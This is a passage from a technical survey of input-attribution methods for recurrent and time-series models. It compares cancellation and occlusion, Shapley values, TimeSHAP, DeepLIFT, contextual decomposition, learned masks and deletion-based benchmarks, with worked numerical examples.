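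For a forecast, the sign of the change in output doesn't determine the sign of the change in error, as the earlier traffic example showed. For a classifier, the error is usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and the signs can be confusing when the classifier is wrong. Suppose an image shows a 3, but a model gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 3 a probability of 0.4. If cancelling a pixel makes both probabilities 0.5, the effect on the predicted class is −0.1 and the error falls from 0.92 to 0.69, because the pixel had supported the wrong prediction.

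Some measures of error also retrain the model. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) describes leave-one-covariate-out, which refits the model without a feature and measures the loss of predictive power. *Null importance* gives a related definition, based on how much the lowest average error that a class of models can achieve rises when the feature is removed. That increase can't be negative as long as the models with access to the feature can ignore it. Cancellation keeps the model fixed, so its average error effect can be negative. If the average is negative over a large dataset, the model is using the input badly, since a better model could have ignored it. A negative error effect on a single prediction may just be luck.

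### Adding effects with opposite signs

Averaging signed effects over many sequences can make an important input seem irrelevant. If cancelling the 08:00 reading changes the next forecast by −200 on a busy day and +200 on a quiet one, the average is zero. In a linear model with standardised inputs, the signed effects always average zero over the data, however large the weight is, because each effect is proportional to its input and the inputs average zero. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 200, but doesn't show that the direction varied.

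*Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) avoids the problem by squaring. It scores the importance of lag k as

γ_k = C Σ_j √(average over t of (∂ŷ(t)/∂u_j(t−k))²)

where j runs over the input variables and C makes the scores for all lags add up to 100. The method uses gradients instead of cancellation, but the same calculation works for cancellation effects. It is useful for ranking lags and dropping those to which the model barely responds. However, a lag at which higher inputs always raise the prediction can get the same score as one at which they raise it half the time and lower it half the time.

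Signed sums are also useful. In the trend-extending model, cancelling the reading of 600 had effects of −1,200 and +600. Their sum, −600, is the change in the total traffic forecast for the two hours, which could matter to someone planning road capacity. The sum of their absolute values, 1,800, measures how much the individual forecasts moved. Dividing the size of the signed sum by the sum of absolute values gives a measure of agreement. It is one third here, on a scale from 0, when the effects offset one another completely, to 1, when they all have the same sign.

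### Keeping or dropping the sign

Morasso and colleagues say that taking absolute values is common practice and suits many image tasks, where the aim is to find the main features. They argue that direction is essential in medicine because a doctor needs to know whether an increase in a measurement points towards disease. Jang and colleagues similarly object that most time-series methods report only magnitudes, although users typically want to find the inputs that support a prediction. An unsigned map of a misclassified heartbeat would show the evidence for and against the wrong class in the same colour.

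The case for magnitudes is strongest when the aim is to rank inputs by how much the model depends on them. Sorting by signed contribution puts the strongest evidence against a class last, below inputs the model ignores. Cai and colleagues show how this distorts a popular test of attribution methods, which removes the highest-scoring features from every image and retrains the model. Accuracy should fall sharply if the scores are good. On handwritten digits, a network retrained without the features that integrated gradients scored highest still reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% after random removal.

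They attribute this largely to pixels with negative scores, which the test leaves in place. A vertical stroke, for instance, may be strong evidence for a 1 and count against a 7, even though many 7s contain it. The test then deletes the stroke from the 1s and leaves it in the 7s, so a retrained network can recognise a 7 by the stroke alone. One of their remedies is to remove features in order of the absolute value of their scores.

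*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) tests direction and magnitude separately. Removing the features with the most negative contributions should raise the model's output, while removing those with the largest absolute contributions should lower its performance. The first test checks the signs directly, but the second checks magnitude less directly because it measures performance, and a feature with a large contribution may have misled the model.

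## What the size of an effect says

The model doesn't necessarily rely more on a reading with an effect of −300 vehicles than on one with an effect of −80. The first reading may just have been unusually high, or closer in time to the forecast. An input can also have an effect of zero because another input already produces the same result, even though the model would use the first input if the second were missing.

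### Where the size comes from

In the network x(t) = tanh(0.8x(t−1) + u(t)), used earlier to show how later inputs change an effect, the cancellation effect at lag k is a product:

e(T+k;T) = −u(T) × s(T) × 0.8^k × s(T+1) × … × s(T+k)

As before, s(t) is the average slope of tanh between the two runs. The term u(T) is the input's distance from zero, and s(T) is the network's sensitivity at the cancelled step. The factor 0.8^k is the decay over the lag, and the remaining slopes depend on the later inputs. The table shows the calculation for the effect of cancelling u(1) on the second state.

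| u(1) | u(2) | Distance from zero | Sensitivity | Decay | Later input | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.8 | 0.892 | −0.544 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.332 | 0.8 | 0.831 | −0.662 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.762 | 0.8 | 0.0057 | −0.0035 |

Tripling the first input increases the effect by only about a fifth, because tanh flattens out and the sensitivity falls. As before, a large second input almost removes the effect.

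In a linear network, the slopes are constant, so the effect at a given lag is proportional to the input. Suppose a traffic model adds 0.3 times the latest count to its forecast at every hour. Cancelling a count of 1,000 at 08:00 has an effect of −300, and cancelling a count of 20 at 03:00 has an effect of −6. A chart of these effects would reproduce the daily traffic curve, even though the model gives every reading the same weight. Dividing each effect by −u(T) gives 0.3 for both hours. The undivided effect better measures how far a reading moved the forecast, while the divided effect better measures how strongly the model responds to each vehicle.

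In a larger network, matrices replace these numbers, so the factors are harder to separate. An analyst can still hold some of them fixed by comparing effects at the same lag or by rerunning the model with different later inputs.

### Redundant inputs

Consider a network that outputs the highest input it has received so far:

h(t) = max(h(t−1), u(t)), with h(0) = 0

The inputs 1, 0, 1 produce the outputs 1, 1, 1. Cancelling step 1 changes the outputs to 0, 0, 1, so the effects are −1, −1 and 0. Cancelling step 3 has no effect, because the network still holds the 1 from step 1. But cancelling both steps lowers the final output by 1.

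Cancelling either input alone doesn't change the final output, yet that output depends entirely on at least one of them being present. A zero effect therefore shows only that the prediction would have been the same without that one input, not that the model ignores it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe their method in similarly narrow terms, as a way to evaluate the importance of the absence of a single component.

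*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with an output that equals the sum of two inputs but can't exceed 1. When both inputs are 1, zeroing either one leaves the output at 1. The gradient is also zero there, so gradient scores fail to reflect either input's contribution.

Redundancy is common in real records. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of measurements, and filled any gaps by repeating the last available value. A blood test taken once might then appear in twelve consecutive hours, so cancelling it in one hour leaves eleven copies.

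Converting raw scores into probabilities can also make inputs redundant. Suppose two inputs each add 100 to a raw score y, and the model reports the probability σ(y). When both inputs are present, cancelling either one leaves the probability at almost exactly 1. When only one is present, cancelling it lowers the probability to 0.5. The raw score falls by 100 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues use a similar example to argue for explaining the raw score. For models with several classes, they also subtract the mean contribution over all classes, which removes any amount an input adds equally to every class.

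### Inputs that work only together

Suppose that the final output is u(1) × u(3), and both inputs are 1. An LSTM could approximate this by storing u(1) in its cell and using u(3) to open the output gate. Cancelling either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Cancelling both also has an effect of −1, but the two separate effects add up to −2.

The gap between joint and separate effects measures how two inputs interact:

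interaction = e(both cancelled) − e(1 cancelled) − e(3 cancelled)

For the final output, the interaction between two inputs is −1 in the max network, +1 in the product network and 0 in any linear network. Testing every pair of steps takes 276 joint cancellations for a 24-hour record and 306,936 for a 784-pixel digit image. These tests can still miss redundancy among three inputs that duplicate one another, because cancelling any two of them has no effect.

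### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. To apply them here, imagine cancelling the steps one after another in some order until none are left, and recording how much the prediction changes at each cancellation. A step's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

φ(T) = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and T) − v(S)]

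where n is the number of steps, S runs over all sets of steps that don't include T, and v(S) is the prediction with the steps in S cancelled. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before T.

In the max network, only steps 1 and 3 matter, because the input at step 2 is already zero. If the analyst cancels step 1 first, the final output doesn't change until they also cancel step 3, so step 1 gets 0 and step 3 gets −1. Canceling step 3 first reverses these numbers, so each step averages −0.5. In the product network, whichever step the analyst cancels first gets −1 and the other gets 0, so each step again averages −0.5.

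| Effect on the final output | Max network | Product network |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 cancelled | 0 | −1 |
| Step 3 cancelled | 0 | −1 |
| Both cancelled | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each step | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the effect of cancelling everything, so they don't lose credit when inputs are redundant or count any credit twice. But they are identical in the two networks, even though one network needs only one of the inputs and the other needs both. The effects of cancelling each input separately do differ between the networks. Shapley values can also mislead about what happens when a single input fails. If a sensor failed at step 3 of the max network, the final output wouldn't change, even though that step's Shapley value is −0.5.

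The size of an effect also depends on the replacement value. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) describes an invented trading rule that sells a security just after its price peaks, which requires comparing three consecutive prices. For the prices 9, 10 and 9, setting either or both of the outer prices to zero leaves the peak in place. The outer prices therefore have zero effects and zero Shapley values, even though the rule always uses them. Replacing either one with 11 would stop the sale.

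Another drawback is that the altered sequences are less realistic than those from single cancellations, because on average half of the other steps are already zero when a step is cancelled.

The largest drawback is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require a run for every possible set of cancelled steps, or 2^n runs for n steps. That is about 16.8 million runs for a 24-hour record and roughly 10^236 for a digit image. Each run yields a prediction at every step, so the same runs provide Shapley values for the whole table of effects.

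### TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, estimate Shapley values for recurrent models from a sample of these runs. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and applied the method to customers' histories of bank events. Each run keeps some of the events, called a coalition, and replaces the others with average values from the training data. TimeSHAP then fits a linear approximation to the model's scores:

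g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_l z_l

Here l is the number of events, and z_j is 1 if the run keeps event j and 0 if it doesn't. The constant w₀ is the model's score when every event is average, and w_j is the estimated Shapley value of event j. A positive value means that the event raised the score, so the signs are the opposite of those for cancellation effects. The fit gives a coalition of k events the weight

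(l − 1) / [C(l,k) × k × (l − k)]

where C(l,k) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 14 events, a coalition that keeps 1 or 13 of them gets about 900 times the weight of one that keeps 7.

KernelSHAP alters only the current input and leaves the hidden state unchanged, so it can't attribute a prediction to earlier events. TimeSHAP extends KernelSHAP by altering the whole sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to explain each intermediate prediction from all the steps up to that point. The results form a triangular table like the one for cancellation effects.

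Long histories are a problem for TimeSHAP because the number of coalitions doubles with every event. Among 1,000 sequences that Bento and colleagues' model had flagged as fraud, the median length was about 139 events, which allows about 7 × 10^41 coalitions. They sampled 32,000. To reduce the number needed, they group old events together:

1. Split the sequence into an older and a more recent block, starting with only the latest event in the recent block.
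2. Compute the exact Shapley values of the two blocks, which takes four coalitions.
3. If the older block's value is below a tolerance, treat the whole block as one event from then on. Otherwise, move the split one event further back and repeat.

With a tolerance of 0.025, the median length fell to 14 events, and the share of sequences short enough for exact values rose from 10% to 58.3%. Across ten repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still a wide spread. Grouping can also hide important events. If one old event raises the score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the block's total may be close to zero, in which case the algorithm will group them.

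The fraud model was a GRU that scored transactions for signs of account takeover. On average, the current transaction accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the current transaction contributed 0.001. A change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48, and the transaction just before the current one contributed 0.24. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of a settings change, a login and then a transaction as typical of stolen accounts.

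This is better evidence than a zero cancellation effect that the current transaction hardly mattered, because a transaction that only duplicated what earlier events indicated would have received part of the credit. But positive and negative changes could still have offset each other in the average.

TimeSHAP can also score features across the whole history. The customer's age had a high average score, which prompted a later audit. The audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often, which the score alone did not show.

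To score a single cell (one feature of one event, such as the amount of a transaction), TimeSHAP has to group again. A sequence of 60 events with 10 features each, for example, has 600 cells. Keeping separate only the cells where 2 important events meet 3 important features, and grouping the rest, leaves 13 units. In a real sequence with more than 2,000 cells, the unusually high amount of the current transaction accounted for 0.21 of a score of 0.57. The shortcut relies on the most important cells being where important events and features meet. This may not hold if other cells in the same event offset a cell's effect.

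### From a row of effects to one score

Cancelling one step gives a row of effects, and there are several ways to reduce it to a single score. In the max network, step 1 has a largest effect (the peak) of 1 and a sum of absolute effects of 2. Both are 0 for step 3, so both scores rank step 1 higher. The effect on the final output is zero for both steps, so a score that counts only that effect ties them.

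The peak and the sum can also give different rankings. With inputs of 2, 0 and 5, cancelling step 1 changes the outputs by −2, −2 and 0, while cancelling step 3 lowers only the final output, from 5 to 2. Step 3 has the larger peak (3 against 2), but step 1 has the larger sum (4 against 3).

The choice can reverse a whole ranking. The next table condenses the invented traffic effects from the section on measurement.

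| Cancelled reading | Peak | Sum of absolute effects | Mean absolute effect | Effect on the noon forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 300 | 405 | 101 | +5 |
| 09:00 | 260 | 375 | 125 | −25 |
| 10:00 | 210 | 270 | 135 | −60 |
| 11:00 | 190 | 190 | 190 | −190 |

The 08:00 reading ranks highest and the 11:00 reading lowest when readings are compared by peak or sum. The order reverses when they are compared by the mean or by the effect on the noon forecast. Early readings tend to have larger sums because they affect more forecasts before the record ends, while late readings tend to have larger means because their rows contain only short lags, at which effects tend to be largest. The effect on the final output is the natural choice for a classifier that produces a single output at the end. For a model that forecasts every hour, it makes sense to fix a range of lags and compare only readings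 that have effects at all of them.

WinIT averages over a window of later predictions. Each term in the average is the difference between the effects of the two removals described earlier, one from the scored step onwards and the other from the next step onwards. Leung and colleagues use differences because successive readings of a variable often carry the same information, so removing only one may change little.

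For one prediction, the differences add up to the change from removing all the readings, if the window reaches back far enough. Shapley values add up in the same way, but these differences use only one order of removal, from the latest reading to the earliest. With zeros as replacement values, all the credit for the max network's final output would go to step 1, since removing step 3 first changes nothing. In the product network, all the credit would go to step 3. WinIT needs far fewer runs than Shapley values, but it divides the credit between interacting inputs according to when they arrived.

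The analyst also has to choose the window size. WinIT improved greatly on Leung and colleagues' artificial data with a delay of two steps until the window covered three steps, and then levelled off. The delay in real data is usually unknown, so they suggest trying several sizes, which is feasible because the running time grows only in proportion to the window size. They leave a method for choosing the size automatically to future work.

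### Dividing credit inside the network

Some methods handle redundancy by tracing the calculation through the network instead of rerunning it many times. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, such as all zeros, and passes credit backwards from the output to the inputs. At a neuron that computes y = f(x), DeepLIFT's "Rescale" rule multiplies the credit by Δy/Δx, where Δ is the difference from the reference value. A gradient method would multiply by the slope at the current value instead.

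In the capped sum, one neuron computes max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), and the output is 1 minus the neuron's activity. Changing both inputs from 0 to 1 moves the neuron's total from 1 to −1 and its activity from 1 to 0, so Δy/Δx is 0.5. Each input gets a contribution of 0.5, although the gradient and both cancellation effects are zero.

The Rescale rule can fail when an output requires both inputs. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, 3 and 2, cancelling either input lowers the output from 2 to 0, but the rule gives all the credit to the input of 2. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule treats a neuron's positive and negative inputs separately and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added, so each input gets a credit of 1.

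Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated 200-letter DNA sequences into which they had inserted two short patterns, the TAL1 and GATA1 motifs. One output of the network had to detect whether both were present. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes failed to give TAL1 positive credit for this output. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this. When a sequence contained several copies of TAL1, RevealCancel spread the credit among them, much as Shapley values do for redundant inputs.

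DeepLIFT takes only one backward pass, but it requires access to the network's internals, and its scores don't measure the effect of any particular removal. It is also unclear how well it suits recurrent networks. The team's 2016 preprint, *Not Just a Black Box*, claimed that DeepLIFT could handle recurrent memory units with saturating gates, but the 2017 paper lists applying it to recurrent networks as an open question. DeepLIFT's rules cover weighted sums and functions of a single number, while an LSTM also multiplies its gates by other quantities. A variant called DeepSHAP averages the scores over several reference inputs, which gives approximate Shapley values according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

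Contextual decomposition, which the previous section introduced for its treatment of "used to be my favorite", was designed around those multiplications. To divide tanh(y₁ + y₂) between its two terms, Murdoch and colleagues average over both orders of adding them:

L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

If both terms are 2, removing either one lowers the result by only 0.035, because tanh is nearly flat between 2 and 4. The formula gives each term 0.50, and the two shares add up to tanh(4).

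The method divides each gate and candidate value in this way, then expands the products in the cell equation. It assigns a term to the chosen phrase when both factors come from the phrase. A term that multiplies the phrase's share by another word's share counts as an interaction and goes to the rest of the sentence. Repeating this at every step gives the phrase's share of the final hidden state.

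Murdoch and colleagues also score the interaction within a phrase by subtracting the scores of its two parts from the score of the whole. In film reviews, these interaction scores clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") from those that made it negative ("isn't very interesting"). Interaction scores computed the same way from erasure scores separated the two groups less well and overlapped considerably around zero.

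This detail makes the method less general, since the formulas apply only to LSTMs. They also involve choices that the network doesn't determine. Murdoch and colleagues, for example, always add the bias before the other terms because this improved their results. A phrase's score doesn't predict the effect of removing the phrase, because that would also remove its interactions with other words.

### Learned masks

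Masks score all the inputs together by searching for a small set that accounts for the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask resembles the learned mask for heartbeats described earlier, but it gives every variable at every step its own value between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). It also replaces removed inputs with the variable's average over neighbouring steps instead of a constant. Other versions use only past steps or a gradual blur. The optimizer keeps the prediction close to the original, rather than lowering the score for a class, while pushing a chosen fraction of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The analyst can repeat the search with different fractions to find the smallest one that reproduces the prediction to a given accuracy.

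Such a mask identifies inputs that are sufficient for the prediction. Enguehard calls this the preservation game, a term from earlier work on images, and contrasts it with the deletion game, the search for the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the prediction. Suppose that masked inputs become zero and only the final output matters. In the max network, preserving either step 1 or step 3 keeps the output the same, but changing it requires deleting both. In the product network, keeping the output the same requires preserving both steps, and deleting either one changes it. Comparing the two games therefore distinguishes the two networks, which Shapley values fail to do.

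A preservation mask by itself can be misleading when inputs are redundant. It may give step 1 of the max network a value of 1 and step 3 a value of 0, or the reverse, depending on how the optimization goes. The low value means the prediction is preserved without that input as long as the other stays.

Enguehard's own method learns the replacement values along with the mask. He motivates this with a series of regular spikes followed by a larger one that decides the prediction. Averaging or blurring a regular spike flattens it, which can change the prediction and make the spike seem important. A learned replacement can be another regular spike.

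The second network, which generates the replacements from the whole sequence, could copy the original inputs. The mask could then mark everything as unimportant without changing the prediction. Enguehard discourages this by penalizing replacement values that differ from zero. On artificial data, the mask's score for how many important inputs it found, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.08 when the penalty was weakened from 1 to 0.1. On intensive-care data, the simpler method of replacing masked values with zeros did almost as well as using learned replacements.

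Cancellation keeps the sign of every change, so it shows whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. Enguehard notes that his method can't show this and describes the limitation as inherent to perturbation-based methods, but it comes from condensing the results into a mask, whose values range only from unimportant to important. A mask fitted to a whole series of predictions also loses the lag, as the heartbeat mask does.

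## How well the method does in controlled tests

Some tests of attribution methods use a task in which only certain inputs matter, so researchers can check whether those inputs get the highest scores. Others remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the prediction changes. Cancellation does very well in some of these tests and badly in others, and the removal tests can make it look better than it is because it also computes its scores by removing inputs.

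### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained small LSTMs, each with a single hidden unit, to add or subtract two numbers placed at random positions in a sequence. The input at each step has two entries. At the two steps containing these numbers, the first entry is the number and the second is zero. At all other steps, the first entry is zero and the second is a random number that the network should ignore. For example, given the sequence (0, 0.7), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.6), (0.5, 0), the network should output 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 for addition and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for subtraction. All the numbers had absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and only the addition task included negative ones.

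The researchers trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps. They then tested the networks on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. To score a step by occlusion, they set both of its entries to zero. The occlusion score is the cancellation effect on the final prediction, with the sign reversed.

If n_a is the first number and n_b the second, their scores should be n_a and n_b for addition, and n_a and −n_b for subtraction. Every other step should score zero. Arras and colleagues measured how closely each score correlated with its number, what share of the total absolute score fell on the two numbers, and how far the sum of the two scores was from the network's output.

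The tests compared occlusion with gradient × input, contextual decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network as relevance. A neuron that adds up weighted inputs divides its relevance among them in proportion to what each contributed to the sum. Where an LSTM multiplies a signal by a gate, the most successful version of LRP gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) justifies this rule by expanding the product around a point where it is zero. A gate never quite reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, and changing the gate there doesn't change the product.

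The table gives averages over the 50 networks.

| Task and method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share on the two numbers | Squared error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Addition: ideal** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Occlusion | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.0002 |
| Gradient × input | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.7% | 0.0024 |
| LRP | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.95% | 0.000002 |
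| Contextual decomposition | 99.997% | 99.997% | 99.9% | 0.00004 |
| **Subtraction: ideal** | 100% | −100% | 100% | 0 |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% | 0.0006 |
| LRP | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% | 0.0008 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% | 0.05 |

Occlusion was almost perfect on addition. On subtraction, only 25.4% of its total score fell on the two numbers, and the rest fell on steps that the network should have ignored. This is a poor result, since spreading the score evenly over all 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% on the two numbers. The error of the sum was also poor, since giving both numbers a score of zero would produce an error of about 0.04. Results varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for the share and 19 for the correlation with the second number.

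Subtraction is the harder test because order matters. A subtraction network uses its gates to store whether a number has already arrived, which an addition network doesn't need to do because it can add up the first entries as they arrive. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network always received two numbers in training and handles the input poorly when one is missing.

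That doesn't explain why the other steps scored so highly, since cancelling one of them leaves both numbers in place. But cancelling a step also creates the input (0, 0), which never occurred in training. The network may use a nonzero second entry to identify the steps to ignore, and so treat (0, 0) as another number. An extra zero doesn't change a sum, but in subtraction it could disrupt the network's record of which number came first. If so, the effects would accurately describe the network's response to an unfamiliar input, but not how it normally subtracts.

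Arras and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. The test is strict enough to reject some methods completely. Three other versions of LRP, which give some relevance to the gates, put only 18% to 54% of the relevance on the two numbers even in the addition task.

### Finding the subject of a sentence

In "the children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used such agreement to test attribution methods on more than a million English sentences. They trained an LSTM, a GRU and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine convolution with a simple gated recurrent layer, to predict from the preceding words whether a verb would be singular or plural. When a network predicted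 correctly, they checked whether the attribution method gave the subject the highest score.

Occlusion, which replaced one word's vector with zeros, found the subject in 85% to 91% of cases, depending on the network. Omission found it in 79% to 81%, and LRP in 86% to 91%. Choosing a word at random would succeed 27% of the time, and always choosing the last word before the verb would succeed 66% or 67% of the time.

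Poerner and colleagues suggest that omission did worse because deleting a word disrupts the syntax more than leaving a blank in its place. But the ranking changed when they removed several words at once and gave each word the average effect of all the windows containing it. With three-word windows, occlusion succeeded in 71% to 74% of cases and omission in 73% to 77%. With seven-word windows, occlusion fell to between 63% and 65%, slightly worse than always choosing the last word. Neighbouring words share six of their seven windows, so it is hard to single out one of them from the averages.

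Wide windows worked much better when the evidence was spread over many words. In a second test, the researchers joined sentences from different documents and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. On Yelp reviews, single-word occlusion succeeded for 74% of an LSTM's predictions, barely above the 70% expected by chance. Seven-word windows raised this to 93%. On posts from 20 internet newsgroups, they raised the rate from 60% to 74%, with 22% expected by chance. Reviews and posts often contain redundant evidence, whereas a verb usually agrees with a single noun.

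Both tests have imperfect answer keys. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural, but a method that selects it gets no credit. A positive review can also contain negative sentences. Since each key applies to every method, Poerner and colleagues consider the comparisons between methods more reliable than the absolute figures.

The agreement task also shows how well the methods explain a network's errors. When a network predicted the wrong form of the verb, the researchers checked whether the top-scoring word was a noun that matched the wrong prediction. For example, if the network predicted a singular verb for a plural subject, a singular noun nearby might have caused the error. Single-word occlusion gave such a noun the top score in 44% to 50% of cases, and LRP did so in 52% to 63%. Some errors may have had other causes, so a perfect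 method might not reach 100%.

### Judging removal by removal

For most real tasks, the correct attribution scores are unknown, so researchers often test a method by deleting the inputs it scores highest. Arras and colleagues did this in the sentiment experiment described earlier, deleting up to three words from each film review. They used 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and a bidirectional LSTM that picked the correct class out of five 46.3% of the time.

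They scaled the results so that deleting random words counted as 0 and deleting words in the order given by probability-based occlusion counted as 100. When they deleted the most relevant words from correctly classified sentences, LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient × input 66. When they deleted the least relevant words from misclassified sentences, the figures were 49, 36 and 31. Occlusion's own 100 is therefore a reference point and not a result. Arras and colleagues chose it because occlusion computes its scores in much the same way as the test, by removing a word and recording the change. (They scored words by zeroing their vectors and tested them by deletion, but zeroing the words in the test too gave similar results.)

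This makes the test circular for occlusion, which scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is removed. If the test then removes the top-scoring word and measures the fall, no other method can do better, because occlusion has already picked the word whose removal causes the largest fall. This would be true even if the network were reacting only to the strangeness of the altered sentence.

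A test that zeroes the high-scoring steps would not have exposed occlusion's failure on subtraction. Zeroing steps that the network should have ignored changed the output, so occlusion gave them high scores. Zeroing them again in the test would produce the same change, which would count as a success. LRP's score of 97 is better evidence because LRP computes its scores without removing anything.

The advantage is guaranteed only for the first removal. After that, the effect of removing another input depends on which inputs are already gone, and occlusion can rank redundant inputs too low.

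Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, avoided deleting single words because removing even an irrelevant word can change the prediction by making the sentence ungrammatical. They chose 142 film-review texts made up of two sentences joined by "but", such as "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious". For each text, they deleted the part that a method scored higher and recorded the fall in the predicted probability:

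S = (1/N) Σ [y(x) − y(x without the higher-scoring part)]

Here y is the probability of the class and N is the number of texts. The measure doesn't require the true labels, and it leaves the text more natural than word deletion does.

REAT divides the final hidden state into contributions from each word or phrase and accounts for how much of each contribution later gates discard. In its developers' own tests, it scored 0.318 on an LSTM, while the best competitor, integrated gradients, scored 0.253. A simpler version of REAT that ignored forgetting scored 0.207. On a GRU, REAT scored 0.311, only slightly ahead of gradient × input at 0.301.

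Du and colleagues did not include occlusion in this comparison. An occlusion method that deleted each part in turn would achieve the highest possible score, because it would always choose the part whose deletion caused the larger fall. The test is useful for comparing methods that don't use deletion, and running both deletions for every text would show how close these methods come to the maximum.

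### Opposite effects in the same test

When a deletion test removes many inputs at once, opposite effects can offset one another, as they did in the earlier comparison of signed and unsigned integrated gradients. Jang and colleagues argue that this has skewed evaluations of time-series methods.

They propose the one-at-a-time measure from that comparison instead, and rank inputs by absolute score. Let x_k be the series after k removals and F(x_k) the vector of class probabilities. The cumulative prediction difference is

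CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes over all classes and K is the total number of removals. Suppose that removing one reading lowers the probability of survival from 0.6 to 0.3 and removing a second returns it to 0.6. Comparing only the start and the end gives a difference of zero. The CPD is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because the probability of death changes by the same amount each time.

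A second measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), uses the same sum but removes the inputs with the lowest absolute scores first. A good method should have a high CPD and a low CPP.

Jang and colleagues also developed TIMING, an attribution method that modifies integrated gradients. TIMING keeps randomly chosen stretches of the series at their actual values and scales only the rest up from zero, so the altered series stay closer to real data. The scores also reflect what happens when the usual relations between readings break down.

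The main experiment used a GRU that predicted deaths from intensive-care records, and it replaced removed values with zeros. The last column below gives the share of predictions that stayed the same when the top 20% of values were removed together, so lower is better. ContraLSP is a recent method that learns a mask.

| Method | CPD after 50 removals | CPD after 100 removals | Predictions unchanged after removing 20% at once |
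|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.505 | 97.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 0.469 | 97.4% |
| Enguehard's learned masks | 0.204 | 0.281 | 93.2% |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.038 | 98.9% |
| Feature occlusion | 0.016 | 0.034 | 99.1% |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.028 | 92.1% |

ContraLSP scored best of all the methods when the inputs were removed all at once, but worst on CPD. This supports the claim that the choice of measure can determine which method ranks first. Jang and colleagues conclude that the mask methods tend to give zero importance to inputs that count against the prediction. CPD is the fairer measure for scores meant to capture effects in both directions, but alternately removing inputs with opposite effects can inflate the total. The researchers therefore advise against using the scores' signs to order the removals.

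TIMING's lead over integrated gradients in this table is about the size of the standard error, which was 0.021 for both methods after 50 removals. Its lead was much larger on some other datasets. On data from industrial boilers, with 10% of the values removed, TIMING scored 1.578 and integrated gradients scored 0.752. The results also depended on what replaced the removed values. On the intensive-care records, TIMING scored 0.597 and GradSHAP, an older gradient method, scored 0.522 when the replacements were zeros, but both scored 0.250 when they were averages.

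Feature occlusion's very low CPD is surprising because the method itself works by removing values. A mismatch in replacement values may explain this. Jang and colleagues describe feature occlusion as using either zeros or uniform noise, while this test used zeros. If the scores came from noise, they could be high for values that were already zero, and replacing those with zero would change nothing. Occlusion did far better on artificial data in which the important feature switches over time, reaching a CPD of 0.191, close to TIMING's 0.208. The intensive-care result therefore doesn't show that occlusion generally fails.

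### How the replacement value and the class affect the results

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied the effect of replacement values systematically. They used convolutional classifiers, not recurrent ones, but the problem they found comes from the deletion test and could affect any classifier. Their measure, the degradation score, compares two orders of removal:

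DS = average over removals of (P_low − P_high)

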